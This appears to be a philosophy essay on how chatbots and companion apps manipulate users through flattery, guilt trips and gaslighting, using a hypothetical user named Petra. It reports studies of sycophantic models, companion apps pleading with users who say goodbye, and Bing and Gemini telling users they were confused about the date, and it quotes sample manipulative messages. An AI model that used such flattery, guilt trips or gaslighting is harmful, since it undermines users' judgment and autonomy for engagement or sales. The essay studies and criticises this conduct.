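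Greenspan's view suggests a way to distinguish courtship from Petra's app. People who are courting generally expect charm from each other, and both can use it. Someone who pays for a companion app also expects charm, and may want it very much. But her agreeing to warm conversation doesn't necessarily mean she has agreed to let a company use that warmth to lengthen her sessions or sell her things.

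### Sympathy from a machine

Suppose the app writes, "I really feel for you." If the app feels nothing, the sentence is literally false. But it might be a convention, like the condolences in a letter from an insurance company, which nobody takes as evidence that the company is grieving. Or it might just be a friendly way to introduce advice that would have been the same without it. The sentence could count as trickery only if it is read literally and Petra believes it.

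Knowing that the speaker is a machine does not remove the appeal of its sympathy. Psyche describes an experiment in which 556 participants rated responses from ChatGPT, expert crisis responders and people with no expertise. They found the chatbot's responses more compassionate and preferred them. The gap narrowed but persisted when the researchers told them which responses came from the chatbot, so only part of the appeal seems to have depended on not knowing. Parmy Olson, in a column in The Korea Herald, describes a woman who had been in a relationship with ChatGPT for more than 18 months. She complained of its limited memory and generic statements, so she clearly knew it was not a man, but she felt that she had come too far to "delete him".

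Such a user can still be mistaken about the machine. If Petra stays at home to please the app, and the app has no wishes to satisfy, her reason is worse than it would be with a friend. In this respect the trickery account applies more easily to charm by a machine than to charm by a person, provided she really thinks the app has wishes.

A user can also misjudge what a chatbot's praise means. Bill, a television illustrator in the Psyche article, was delighted when ChatGPT described his plan for wooing a cashier as "authentic". He lost interest after realising, as he put it, that it had no opinions and was "just telling me what I wanted to hear". Bill had known all along that ChatGPT was a machine, but he had mistakenly thought its approval reflected an assessment of his plan.

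### Experiments on flattering chatbots

AI researchers use the term "sycophancy" for excessive agreement or flattery by a chatbot. The best-known case involved an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released over 24 and 25 April 2025. By 27 April the company had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the responses as "overly supportive but disingenuous". A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) added that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

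Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. But the company's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to train the model. Under the three-part definition, a thumbs-up is a response that benefits the agent. If people gave it because the praise pleased them, and not because the answer was good, this is close to what Kenton and colleagues feared in 2021, a system that steers its own raters. OpenAI's statements describe how the model behaved but include no measurements of what users came to believe or did as a result.

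Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured some of these effects in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They selected posts in which people had asked a Reddit community whether they were in the wrong and the community had decided that they were. The 11 models they tested sided with the poster in 51% of these cases on average. In an example quoted by The Decoder, someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins, and GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable".

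They then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined having written one of four such posts and read an AI response that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In the second, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. The table shows how results for the sycophantic version differed from those for the other version. The first two rows also give the difference in points on a seven-point scale.

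| Outcome | Imagined conflict | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 points (62%) | +1.04 points (25%) |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −1.45 points (28%) | −0.49 points (10%) |
| Rated quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's morality | +6% | +9% |
| Willingness to use it again | +13% | +13% |

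Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the peer-reviewed version in *Science* under the same title. It includes three experiments with 2,405 participants in total, and also found that people became less willing to repair a conflict after a single interaction.

A friendly tone had much less effect than the verdict. In the imagined conflicts, whether the AI sounded like a close friend or a machine made no difference to how right participants thought they themselves were, and had only modest effects on their trust in the AI's morality and their willingness to return. Participants were also about as likely to describe the sycophantic chatbot as objective as the other chatbot, which was Bill's mistake, and a label saying "this is an AI" would not have corrected it.

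The live experiment's comparison exaggerates the risk of flattery to ordinary users. Both chatbots were biased, one for the user and one against, so some of the difference may come from the harshness of the second. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included a group with no chatbot. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to someone else. Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one that the researchers had instructed to be more sycophantic.

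The ordinary chatbot was flattering in all 30 tasks, and was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Yet talking to it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the reverse. On questions with a correct answer, the chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, which suggests that people learned something from it despite the flattery. The more sycophantic chatbot had a weaker moderating effect, but its users still did not end up further apart than people who had decided alone. They also found it less useful and less enjoyable.

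Conlon and Schwardmann also summarize two smaller bodies of evidence. Rathje and colleagues (2025) found that standard models did not change attitudes to four polarized political issues, although openly sycophantic models sometimes did. Sun and Wang (2026) studied attitudes to self-driving cars and found that agreement without flattery increased trust in the AI but hardly changed those attitudes.

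These results are compatible if flattery matters most when people are judging themselves. Deciding whether to apologize to a friend often involves judging one's own character, while deciding how to divide a sum of money seldom does. No experiment has yet tested this explanation directly by asking the same people both kinds of question.

All of the experiments show influence, but it is less certain that any of them shows manipulation. The imagined conflicts come closest, because the sycophantic responses made people more confident of a view that a large group of outsiders had rejected. That may count as manipulation on Hanna's version of the trickery account, if the outsiders were right. In the live chats nobody checked who was right, so some participants may have had good reason to feel vindicated. But the sycophantic chatbot took their side whatever they had done, which is the indifference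 that Klenk describes. Its responses also mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, so they may have drawn attention away from something that mattered.

### Encouragement and a sales pitch

Salespeople have long used flattery, and chatbots now sell things too. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot promoted sponsored products to people who were choosing what to buy. Even when the researchers labelled these products and warned participants about them in advance, 55.5% chose one. When they instructed the chatbot to conceal its intent, 40.7% did. The people it had persuaded valued their choices at least as highly as people who had chosen without persuasion. These results show that influence can be open and still very effective, but they cover the sales talk as a whole, so the contribution of flattery is unknown.

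Suppose Petra has shown her app a short story and asks whether she should pay £180 for a writing course sold by the app's maker. It might reply: "The scene at the station works because the sisters never say what they're angry about. The ending is rushed. The course is mostly about plot, so it could help, but I'd rewrite the last page first." Or it might reply: "I've read thousands of stories, and hardly any have moved me like this. You're a real writer, Petra, and real writers deserve the best. Shall I sign you up?"

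Both messages praise her and may make her like the app more, and the company gains if she buys the course after either one. But the first tells her what is good about the story and what the course might do for it. She can reread the scene and see whether she agrees. The second tells her nothing about the course and contains at least one claim that is probably false, that the story moved the app.

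Now suppose the story really is superb. Calling Petra a real writer is then no exaggeration, but it still isn't a reason to buy the course, which a superb writer may need less than most people do. If the second message works, it does so by getting her to think about what sort of person she is when she should be thinking about what she would get for £180. And if the app sends that message to everyone who asks about the course, whatever they have written, the praise is no evidence that her story is good.

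## Guilt trips

A guilt trip makes someone feel that what they are about to do is wrong, but an honest reminder of a duty can have the same effect. Suppose Petra is getting ready to leave for her sister's and has forgotten that she promised to feed her neighbour's dog tonight. The app writes, "Didn't you say you'd feed the dog next door? Your neighbour's away until Sunday." Petra feels guilty, and by the time she has fed the dog it is too late to go. The app gets its long conversation. It might have got the same result by writing "I'd been looking forward to this all day. But go, if she matters more to you", but only that message would have been a guilt trip.

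### When guilt fits

On the trickery account, the difference is whether the guilt suits the situation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Vance Kasten used inappropriate guilt as an example of manipulation in 1980.

Petra's guilt is appropriate only if she has done something wrong and the feeling is in proportion to it. Visiting her sister wrongs nobody, so she has no reason to feel guilty about it. If the neighbour's son had promised to feed the dog and forgotten, the dog would be just as hungry and Petra might well decide to feed it, but she would have nothing to feel guilty about. If Petra's own lapse only makes the dog wait two hours for its dinner, a twinge of guilt is enough. An app that wrote "He trusts you, and you're leaving him to starve" would be guilt-tripping her by exaggerating a real lapse.

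Proportion is often the hardest of these to judge. Janice's parents may really have been afraid about her holiday in Brazil, and a considerate daughter would give that some weight, perhaps by phoning home more often. But taking the holiday isn't wrong, so guilt strong enough to make her cancel it is far too strong. This may be why the exception Noggle considers in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers guilt about seriously immoral plans. Almost any plan disappoints somebody, so someone who wants to induce guilt can usually find something true to mention. Guilt that makes someone abandon a plan is appropriate only if the wrong is a good enough reason to abandon it.

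People also disagree about what is wrong. Suppose a vegan makes a friend feel guilty about ordering a steak. On Noggle's 1996 view, she does not manipulate him if she sincerely thinks he ought to feel guilty. On Hanna's view, whether she manipulates him depends on whether eating meat really is wrong, so they cannot settle whether she manipulated him until they settle that question.

One of the political theorist Keith Dowding's conditions for honest persuasion in a democracy is that persuaders should not appeal to emotions they do not share. The vegan meets this condition if she would feel guilty about eating the steak herself. A chatbot without feelings could never meet it, even when reminding Petra about the dog, so the condition does not work well for machines.

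### Timing and repetition

An appeal to guilt can be fitting at first and become manipulative through repetition. Suppose Petra answers the reminder by saying that a friend will feed the dog. If the app brings up the dog again every few minutes, the later messages give her no new reason to stay. They may make her feel guiltier than the lapse deserves, or keep her attention on a problem she has already solved, and either would be a faulty mental state. If her guilt stays modest and she gives in because she is tired of the subject, the app's behavior is closer to nagging.

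Timing is harder for the trickery account to explain. Suppose the app could have reminded Petra of her promise at noon but waits until she has her coat on, when it is too late to ask anyone else. Everything it tells her is true, her guilt is warranted, and her attention is on something that matters. Yet a friend who did this on purpose would be manipulating her. Moti Gorin's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, handles the case better. He describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. The dog needed feeding just as much at noon, but the app mentioned it only when this would keep Petra at home.

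### Why a guilt trip is seldom hidden

Janice was a problem for the hidden-influence view because she could see what her father was doing. Most guilt trips raise the same problem because, unlike subliminal messages, they depend on the target noticing them. If Petra missed the reproach in "But go, if she matters more to you", she would take it as permission to leave and feel no guilt.

A defender of the view could say that something else stays hidden, namely that Petra's guilt is undeserved. But this is the trickery account's explanation, since it locates the fault in the guilt.

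### Can a user wrong a chatbot by leaving?

The guilt trip in Petra's case depends on the idea that her leaving lets the app down. But she can be guilty toward the app only if she has wronged it, and a thing that has no experiences, and to which nothing matters, cannot be wronged. The app computes a reply when a message arrives and does not wait for her between messages.

The case for reserving judgment on whether a chatbot has experiences or interests is that there is no agreed theory of what having them requires, so nobody knows enough to answer with a confident "no". A chatbot's pleas do not help settle the question, because it has learned from human writing, in which people plead with those who are leaving them, and could produce the same pleas whether or not it felt anything.

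But Petra can reject the guilt without settling this question. Ending an online chat to visit her sister would not wrong a human friend, so it does not wrong the app, whatever the app is. Uncertainty about what chatbots are matters more for other acts, such as tormenting one for fun or permanently deleting a companion of several years.

People can feel guilty toward a machine without believing it has feelings. *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) gives the example of the Tamagotchi, a 1996 toy with a digital creature that died if neglected. Owners knew it was not sentient but looked after it anyway. The sociologist Sherry Turkle concluded that people respond to a machine that seems to need care, regardless of what it understands.

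IBTimes UK's *AI Breakups Are Leaving People Totally Shattered* (2026) describes a more painful example. When Martin, a married man in his fifties, tried to end a relationship with an AI character named Quinn, it replied with pleas such as "Keep me anyway". He knew a program had generated the messages, but part of him felt that someone he loved was begging him to stay. The trickery account can still count this as manipulation, because an emotion can be inappropriate even when the person feeling it believes nothing false.

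### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

Under Robert Goodin's test, an influence is manipulative if it is deceptive and goes against the target's presumed will. Someone's will is often hard to know, but a user who says goodbye has just made it clear that they want to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how companion apps respond at that moment.

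In three collections of real chatbot conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell, and the share rose above half among users who had exchanged many messages. A tactic aimed at farewells therefore applies to a minority of conversations overall, but to many of the longest ones.

They then tested the six most-downloaded companion apps. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with each app's chatbot, and then the researchers sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, 1,200 in all, and two authors classified them. The two judged 59% of PolyBuzz's replies to be emotionally manipulative, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's, 13.5% of Chai's and none of Flourish's.

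The headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish lowers it to 31%. The abstract of an earlier draft gave 43%.

De Freitas and colleagues included Flourish, a wellness app, as a contrast. It is run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and unlike the other apps it sold no premium extras at the time. Its results show that a companion app can let people go politely, but not that its purpose or business model is the reason, since one app may differ from five others in many ways.

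The table lists the six tactics and how often each appeared among the manipulative replies. Some replies combined tactics, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The last two columns come from an experiment in which the researchers tested the first five messages on real people. The example for the sixth tactic is invented.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds spent afterwards |
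|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit: suggests that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already? We were just starting to get to know each other!" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 |
| Emotional neglect: implies that leaving hurts the chatbot | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 42 |
| Emotional pressure to respond: presses the user for an answer | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 1.46 | 55 |
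| Fear of missing out: hints at something worth staying for | "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 3.60 | 98 |
| Physical or coercive restraint: acts as if the user needs permission to leave | "\*Grabs you by the arm before you can leave\* 'No, you're not going.'" | 13% | 1.59 | 63 |
| Ignoring the goodbye: carries on as if the user had not sent it | "So which film should we talk about next?" | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |
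| Neutral reply, for comparison | "Goodbye and take care." | None | 0.23 | 16 |

Only emotional neglect is plainly a guilt trip. Premature exit is milder, and a polite host might say something similar to a departing guest. Even if we didn't count premature exit as manipulation, about a quarter of the replies from the five apps would still qualify.

The audit's results are also harder to interpret when chatbots play fictional characters. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked from popular characters, some of which may have been playing possessive or dramatic parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that playing on the emotions in drama may not be wrong. A person who chose a jealous character might have wanted a jealous reply, but GPT-4o had not chosen any of the characters, so the audit cannot distinguish replies a user would have wanted from unwelcome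 ones.

### Guilt and curiosity

De Freitas and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,458 US adults (3,300 in their abstract). In the first, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes to Jessie, a chatbot the researchers had built on GPT-4. The researchers then told them to say goodbye. Jessie answered with one of the five manipulative messages or the neutral one, and participants could leave at once or chat for up to ten more minutes.

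All five messages kept people longer than the neutral reply. The widely quoted figure of "up to 14 times" more engagement refers to messages sent after the curiosity hook, "before you go, I want to say one more thing". People sent 3.60 messages on average after it, compared with 0.23 after the neutral reply. These conversations were still short, at about a minute and a half and 17 words in all. The guilt trip had the weakest effect. People who read "I need you!" sent 0.93 messages on average and stayed about 26 seconds longer than people who got the neutral reply.

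The researchers also asked participants how guilty, angry and curious they had felt just after Jessie's reply, and how much they had wanted to continue for fun. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the extra engagement. The researchers had half expected this result for guilt, because it usually arises between people who are already close and these participants had known Jessie for 15 minutes. Anger helped to explain why people sent more messages and words after all five tactics, but not why they spent more time. Angry participants seem to have answered back and left. Curiosity explained the effect of the hook, but the guilt trip seems to have made people less curious. Participants recalled all these feelings after the conversation had ended, so their answers are weaker evidence than the differences in what they did.

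Politeness may explain some of what the guilt scale missed. Two of the authors read 250 conversations in which participants had replied at least once after the manipulative message. In 75% of them the participant repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% the participant was polite about it. After the guilt trip, 54% were polite, 21% pushed back and only 2% seemed curious. One participant reassured a pleading Jessie with "You have been more than enough". Another wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". A person who stays briefly to say something kind may be doing it to avoid feeling guilty, and would then have little guilt to report, but the experiment did not test this.

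After the curiosity hook, every participant in this sample who replied showed curiosity, often by asking what Jessie wanted to say. The hook doesn't suggest that leaving is wrong, so it is not a guilt trip. It might still be trickery if Jessie had nothing in particular to say and the participant believed otherwise. In the second experiment, with 1,160 people, the hook worked as well after a five-minute conversation as after a fifteen-minute one. Compared with the neutral reply, it made people more curious but did not make them expect to enjoy the conversation more. The researchers did not compare conversation lengths for the guilt trip, so they do not know whether guilt grows with longer acquaintance.

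### Which messages people objected to

In the third experiment, 1,137 people imagined using a fictional companion app and read one short exchange. They rated all five messages as more manipulative than a neutral reply, but objected to some much more strongly than to others. When they rated how likely they would be to stop using the app on a 100-point scale, the guilt trip averaged 70 and the restraint message 74, compared with 46 for the neutral reply and 43 for the curiosity hook. The guilt trip and the restraint message also made people more inclined to criticize the app to others and to hold the company legally liable. The curiosity hook had no clear effect on any of these three measures.

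Of the five messages, the guilt trip kept people for the shortest time and was one of the two they resented most. A company that had tested its farewells carefully would probably prefer the hook. Yet in the audit, replies implying that leaving hurt the chatbot were more common than hooks. De Freitas and colleagues do not know whether such replies come from developers' instructions, from training that rewards long conversations, or from something else. They also do not know whether the developers are aware of how common the replies are.

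The ratings also bear on the hidden-influence view. People who read the guilt trip recognized it as manipulative, yet it still had some effect on a different group who received it from Jessie. De Freitas (2026) writes in an abstract for a Harvard webinar, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, that people who perceived manipulative intent were less inclined to continue out of curiosity. Noticing may therefore protect people better against the curiosity hook than against the guilt trip. If so, Susser and colleagues' view fits the hook better.

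### From Jessie to long-term companions

The experiments may overstate how well these messages work on people who want to leave. Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so many may not have particularly wanted to go. The neutral reply also closed the conversation, while most of the others invited an answer. A friendly question such as "Are you off anywhere nice?" might also have produced extra messages, and without that comparison we cannot tell how much of the effect comes from manipulation rather than ordinary conversational habit.

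They may also understate how guilt affects people who have long been attached to a companion. An earlier study by De Freitas found that about half of Replika's users had romantic relationships with their companions, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). He and his colleagues later analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from before and after major updates to Replika and ChatGPT, according to Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026). Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum, and some users wrote that their chatbot had become "someone else". People who post on such forums are probably more attached than most users. Grief is also different from guilt, but people who grieve for a chatbot are more likely than Jessie's visitors to feel that they owe it something.

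Researchers at the universities of Surrey and Cardiff provide more direct evidence, reported in Tribuna do Paraná's *Usuários de IA criam laços emocionais e temem perder companheiros "imaginários"*. They analysed 1,131 Reddit posts about Replika and surveyed 610 US adults who had used companion apps. Users felt more vulnerable when a companion seemed to need them, expressed sadness when they were away or made them feel obliged to stay. Many worried that their companion depended on them. Those who saw their companion as capable of emotion tended to report both greater well-being and greater vulnerability. The researchers recommend that companies clearly remind users that companions do not have real emotions. This might help someone who believes the app is lonely, but Martin already knew that Quinn's pleas came from a program.

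## Gaslighting

Gaslighting means making someone doubt their own perception, memory or judgment without good reason, usually so that they will rely on the gaslighter's instead. The word comes from Patrick Hamilton's 1938 play *Gas Light*, in which a husband secretly searches the apartment above his own for jewels. The lamps at home dim whenever he goes out, and he tells his wife that she can't trust her own eyes. In the 1944 film, the husband, Gregory, also tells his wife, Paula, that her memory is failing, and makes it look as if she has been stealing and hiding objects around the house (Spear, 2019, *Epistemic dimensions of gaslighting*). She can't remember doing any of it, which seems to prove him right. Psychoanalysts were writing about "the gaslight phenomenon" by the late 1960s, according to the London Review of Books.

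The app's message to Petra works similarly. The app invents something she said on Tuesday, uses it to suggest that she gets muddled, and offers to decide for her. If she comes to believe that she gets muddled, the app can use that belief again next week without inventing anything.

Spear explains why gaslighting can work on a sensible person. We have to trust our own senses and memory, because any attempt to check them would rely on them. But it can be reasonable to lose some of that trust. If a close friend tells you that you have been misremembering things lately and that it may be a sign of Alzheimer's, you should take the warning seriously. A gaslighter imitates that friend, and his victim, who trusts both him and herself, has to stop trusting one of them.

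### Does a gaslighter need a motive?

The philosopher Kate Abramson wrote the most influential account in 2014. On her view, gaslighters can't tolerate disagreement from certain people, often those closest to them. They try to undermine the target so thoroughly that she has, in words Spear quotes, "nowhere left to stand from which to disagree". They demand that she see things their way, and threaten her, openly or by implication, if she doesn't. One of Abramson's examples is the 1952 film *Pat and Mike*. After Pat loses a golf tournament, her fiancé Collier suggests that she has worked long enough and should marry him sooner. When she says she feels like a flop, he asks why she doesn't let him take charge. He treats her as unfit to run her own life, though he never says she is mad, and hints that he may withdraw if she disagrees.

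The motive need not be conscious. In *On Gaslighting*, Abramson (2024) calls Gregory a caricature, partly because real gaslighters often have no conscious plan to drive anyone mad.

Abramson plays down the role of evidence because a gaslighter who says "that's crazy" is making a demand, not inviting discussion. Spear objects that Gregory does give Paula evidence, although he fabricates it. Spear also argues that gaslighting always depends on the victim seeing the gaslighter as a credible judge. If Paula stopped trusting Gregory's judgment, he might still frighten her into obeying him, but he could no longer change her opinion of herself.

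In *Dilemmatic Gaslighting*, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini defines gaslighting by the choice the victim faces, not by the speaker's motive. The victim must either believe the speaker and conclude that something is badly wrong with how she forms beliefs, or disbelieve the speaker and damage the relationship. One of his main cases, taken from Abramson, is a woman who told her fellow graduate students in philosophy that people were ignoring her because of her gender. They asked for examples, then went through each one to "demonstrate" that she had misread it or overreacted. Most people who hear the story call it gaslighting without asking what the students were trying to achieve.

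His definition originally required the speaker to cast doubt on a *basic* competence, such as eyesight or memory. Hill (2024), in *Gaslighting and Peer Disagreement*, replied with a version of the story in which the students know that the woman is right but tell her that women can't do advanced statistics. That is surely gaslighting, yet advanced statistics isn't a basic competence. Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *Gaslighting and Epistemic Competence*, accepted the point and removed the word "basic". On the revised definition, A gaslights B if:

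1. A intentionally communicates something to B;
2. B knows, and A is in a position to know, that if it is true, B has good reason to think that she lacks competence in some area;
3. A does not correctly believe it with the kind of justification that knowledge requires, and does not correctly believe with such justification that B lacks that competence; and
4. B gives A's word significant weight.

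The definition is easier than Abramson's to apply to people, since we rarely know what a speaker secretly wants, but it is awkward for chatbots. Leaving aside whether software can communicate intentionally, a system with no beliefs would always satisfy the third condition, even when it correctly told a man that his memory was failing. To apply the definition to a chatbot, we would have to ask whether what it says is true and well supported, rather than what it believes.

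### Self-doubt and ordinary disagreement

The trickery account explains gaslighting better than it explains charm or threats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes gaslighting as tricking the target into a faulty assessment of how reliable her own judgment is. The hidden-influence view also explains gaslighting well, because if Paula in the film *Gaslight* had known who was in the attic, she would have had no reason to doubt her senses.

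The word has since spread far beyond such cases. Merriam-Webster made it the word of the year for 2022, after searches for it rose by 1,740% in a year. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *On Gaslighting*, Abramson complains that people now apply it to dismissal, shaming and betrayal. If every firm contradiction were gaslighting, a chatbot could avoid gaslighting only by agreeing with everyone. On the other hand, *Are you gaslighting me?* points out that having the word lets people name the practice as unjust when it happens to them. A gaslighter can also pass off what he is doing as mere disagreement.

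Stark (2019), in *Gaslighting, Misogyny, and Psychological Oppression*, describes two methods that distinguish gaslighting from reasonable disagreement. Her example is Norm, who is always late to meet his friend Robin. When she complains, he "sidesteps" the evidence by refusing to discuss when he arrived. He then "displaces" the issue onto a defect in her by saying she is too sensitive and has a problem with time. Eventually she wonders whether she is too inflexible. Stark adds that for this to be gaslighting, Robin's complaint must be justifiable and Norm's denial unjustified. If her calendar has a bug and he was on time, he doesn't gaslight her by saying so.

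These cases suggest testing whether the doubt matches how reliable the person is on the matter in question. The friend who warns of Alzheimer's passes if the memory lapses are real. Norm fails because Robin can tell when someone is late. He would fail even if she were oversensitive, since that would not make her wrong about his lateness. Stark agrees, and says Norm would be using a real flaw as an excuse.

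The degree of self-doubt also matters. Kirk-Giannini observes that a competent palaeontologist can be wrong about what killed the dinosaurs, so a colleague who calls her theory implausible gives her little reason to doubt her competence. But someone who mistakes a blue vase for a yellow one in good light probably has something wrong with their eyes.

The test covers only whether the doubt is warranted, and an honest mistake can also produce unwarranted doubt. If Norm's own calendar had the bug, he would have evidence that he was punctual, and Stark would not call his denial gaslighting. Hanna's version of the trickery account, which requires the target's state to actually be faulty, would more readily count it as manipulation. For a chatbot, it makes sense to start with the doubt, because we can assess Petra's memory without first settling what the chatbot thinks of it.

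### Four exchanges with a chatbot

Petra says that her sister's train arrives at seven. The app replies, "The timetable has it at 7:40. Seven was the old time, before the change in May." This is a correction. If the app is right, Petra has reason to doubt only one belief about one train, and she can check it. If the app had added, "You always get times wrong, so leave the planning to me," it would have used a true correction to support a much broader doubt about her reliability, which one outdated train time can't justify.

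The best-known case of a chatbot insisting on an error involved an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023. A user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. Fortune (2023) reported that Bing gave the date as 12 February 2023 and claimed that this was before the film's release in December 2022. It then said it was "very confident" that the year was 2022. When the user said that their phone showed 2023, Bing suggested that the phone was faulty or that the user had changed the date. In another passage, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, it called the user "unreasonable and stubborn" and demanded an apology.

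The security researcher Marcus Hutchins then provoked a similar argument by asking about a different film. When he accused Bing of gaslighting him, it denied this and told him, "You are the one who is confused or delusional," according to PC Gamer's *Bing's AI meltdowns make Portal's cranky GLaDOS look well adjusted*. Silicon Republic cautioned that such shared conversations were hard to confirm, though several users and news sites had reported similar replies. Microsoft soon restricted interactions with the bot. Bing's insistence on the wrong date was even stranger because it could give the correct one when asked directly, as The Decoder noted in *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses*.

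Bing's messages fail the test badly. An adult who has just looked at a calendar is an excellent judge of the year, and being wrong about it would be as worrying as seeing the wrong colour of vase. But Hutchins was trying to trip the bot up, and nothing suggests that he doubted his own mind. Bing did not gaslight him on Kirk-Giannini's definition unless he gave significant weight to what it said, though messages like these could gaslight someone who trusted it more.

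*The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) studied how users respond to manipulative chatbot designs. Some participants, especially those who knew little about AI, tended to believe the chatbot's answers and second-guess themselves. One said that an intrusive personal question "crossed a line and made me uncomfortable", yet still did not call it manipulative. The study did not test arguments about the date, but it does show that some people trust a chatbot over themselves when the two conflict.

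A similar argument about the date took place in November 2025, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. The model denied that the year was 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025). Karpathy showed it news articles and images, which it called fabricated, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. The model's training data ended in 2024, and it was initially offline. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model accused Karpathy of gaslighting it, then apologized once it had access to current information.

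Gemini 3 was as wrong as Bing, but it mostly accused Karpathy of playing a trick. A person falsely accused of lying knows he isn't lying, so the accusation gives him no reason to distrust his senses. If someone he trusted told him he was delusional, he might have a reason to.

An AI can gaslight a user by denying what it said earlier. Suppose the app told Petra on Monday that she could get a refund on the writing course. On Thursday it writes, "I never said that. You must have imagined it." People often misremember the exact wording of a conversation, so the app could fairly ask whether the refund had conditions attached, but it can't fairly suggest that she imagined the whole thing. If the app can no longer see Monday's conversation, it also has no grounds for the denial, and the accurate reply is "I can't see what I told you on Monday."

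Unlike Paula, Petra can scroll up to check what was said. Barca (2025), in *Gaslighting in der Politik*, recalls hearing about a woman who had stopped trusting her memory and went through her calls and messages to check it. A chat history allows the same check as long as the company doesn't alter it. An app that secretly edited or deleted its old messages would be doing what Gregory did when he moved things around the house.

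An app tells its user, Petra, "Your friends tell you what suits them. I'm the only one who's honest with you, so ask me first." This casts doubt on Petra's friends, and only indirectly on her judgment in choosing them, so by itself it is closer to isolation than to gaslighting. It becomes gaslighting if the app adds that she can't see what her friends are like because she is a hopeless judge of people. Even without that, the message makes later gaslighting easier, because her friends are the people most likely to tell her that her memory is fine. If Petra has described a friend who keeps borrowing money and never repays it, the app may reasonably suggest caution. But one bad friend is no evidence that the rest are dishonest, and doesn't justify relying only on a program that knows her friends mainly through what she has typed.

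### One false statement or a pattern

Merriam-Webster defines gaslighting as manipulation "usually over an extended period of time". *A Theoretical Framework for Studying the Phenomenon of Gaslighting* (2025) also describes it as making someone doubt their sense of reality over time. But Kirk-Giannini thinks one statement can be enough. On this view, someone is gaslighting you if they try to convince you that a large yellow vase is blue while you are looking at it in ideal conditions.

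Both sides seem to be right about different things. A single message can make Petra doubt a memory she has good reason to trust, and there is no obvious reason to wait for more messages before objecting. But one message will seldom make her feel, as Paula did, that she can't trust her mind at all. That usually takes repetition and a victim who gradually goes along with it. In *Normative Isolation*, Bagnoli (2023) treats the victim's acquiescence as a necessary part of gaslighting.

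Most single falsehoods are not gaslighting, even if a chatbot repeats them often. If a chatbot falsely tells Petra that a road is closed, it deceives her about the road without implying anything about her mind. It starts to gaslight her when she says she has just driven along that road and it tells her that she can't have.

### Challenging a delusion

Suppose a user called Martin Webb tells a chatbot that the newsreader on television is sending him private messages. He hasn't slept for three nights. The chatbot replies: "I don't think she is. Everyone watching hears the same words. Going without sleep can make things like this feel very real. Could you ring your brother tonight, and a doctor in the morning?"

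This reply is meant to make him doubt his own judgment, and if it works he may rely on other people's for a while, but it isn't gaslighting. The doubt matches how unreliable his judgment about the newsreader is at the moment, and the chatbot gives him reasons he can consider. It also sends him to people who know him, whereas a gaslighting chatbot would encourage him to depend on it. The protective aim doesn't make the difference. If the chatbot claimed to have telephoned the television station, it would be lying to him with the same aim, which would at most justify the lie.

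The AI also has to limit its doubt to the matter on which he is unreliable. If he complains the next day that the app has charged him twice, and it has, a reply that blames his "paranoid thoughts" would be gaslighting even though he really had such thoughts. Lund and Gardiner described a human case in 1977, in which a retirement home repeatedly had an elderly woman committed to hospital for psychosis. Her symptoms always disappeared without treatment soon after she got there. The home's staff turned out to have been gaslighting her, and they knew she had suffered from paranoid psychosis 15 years earlier.

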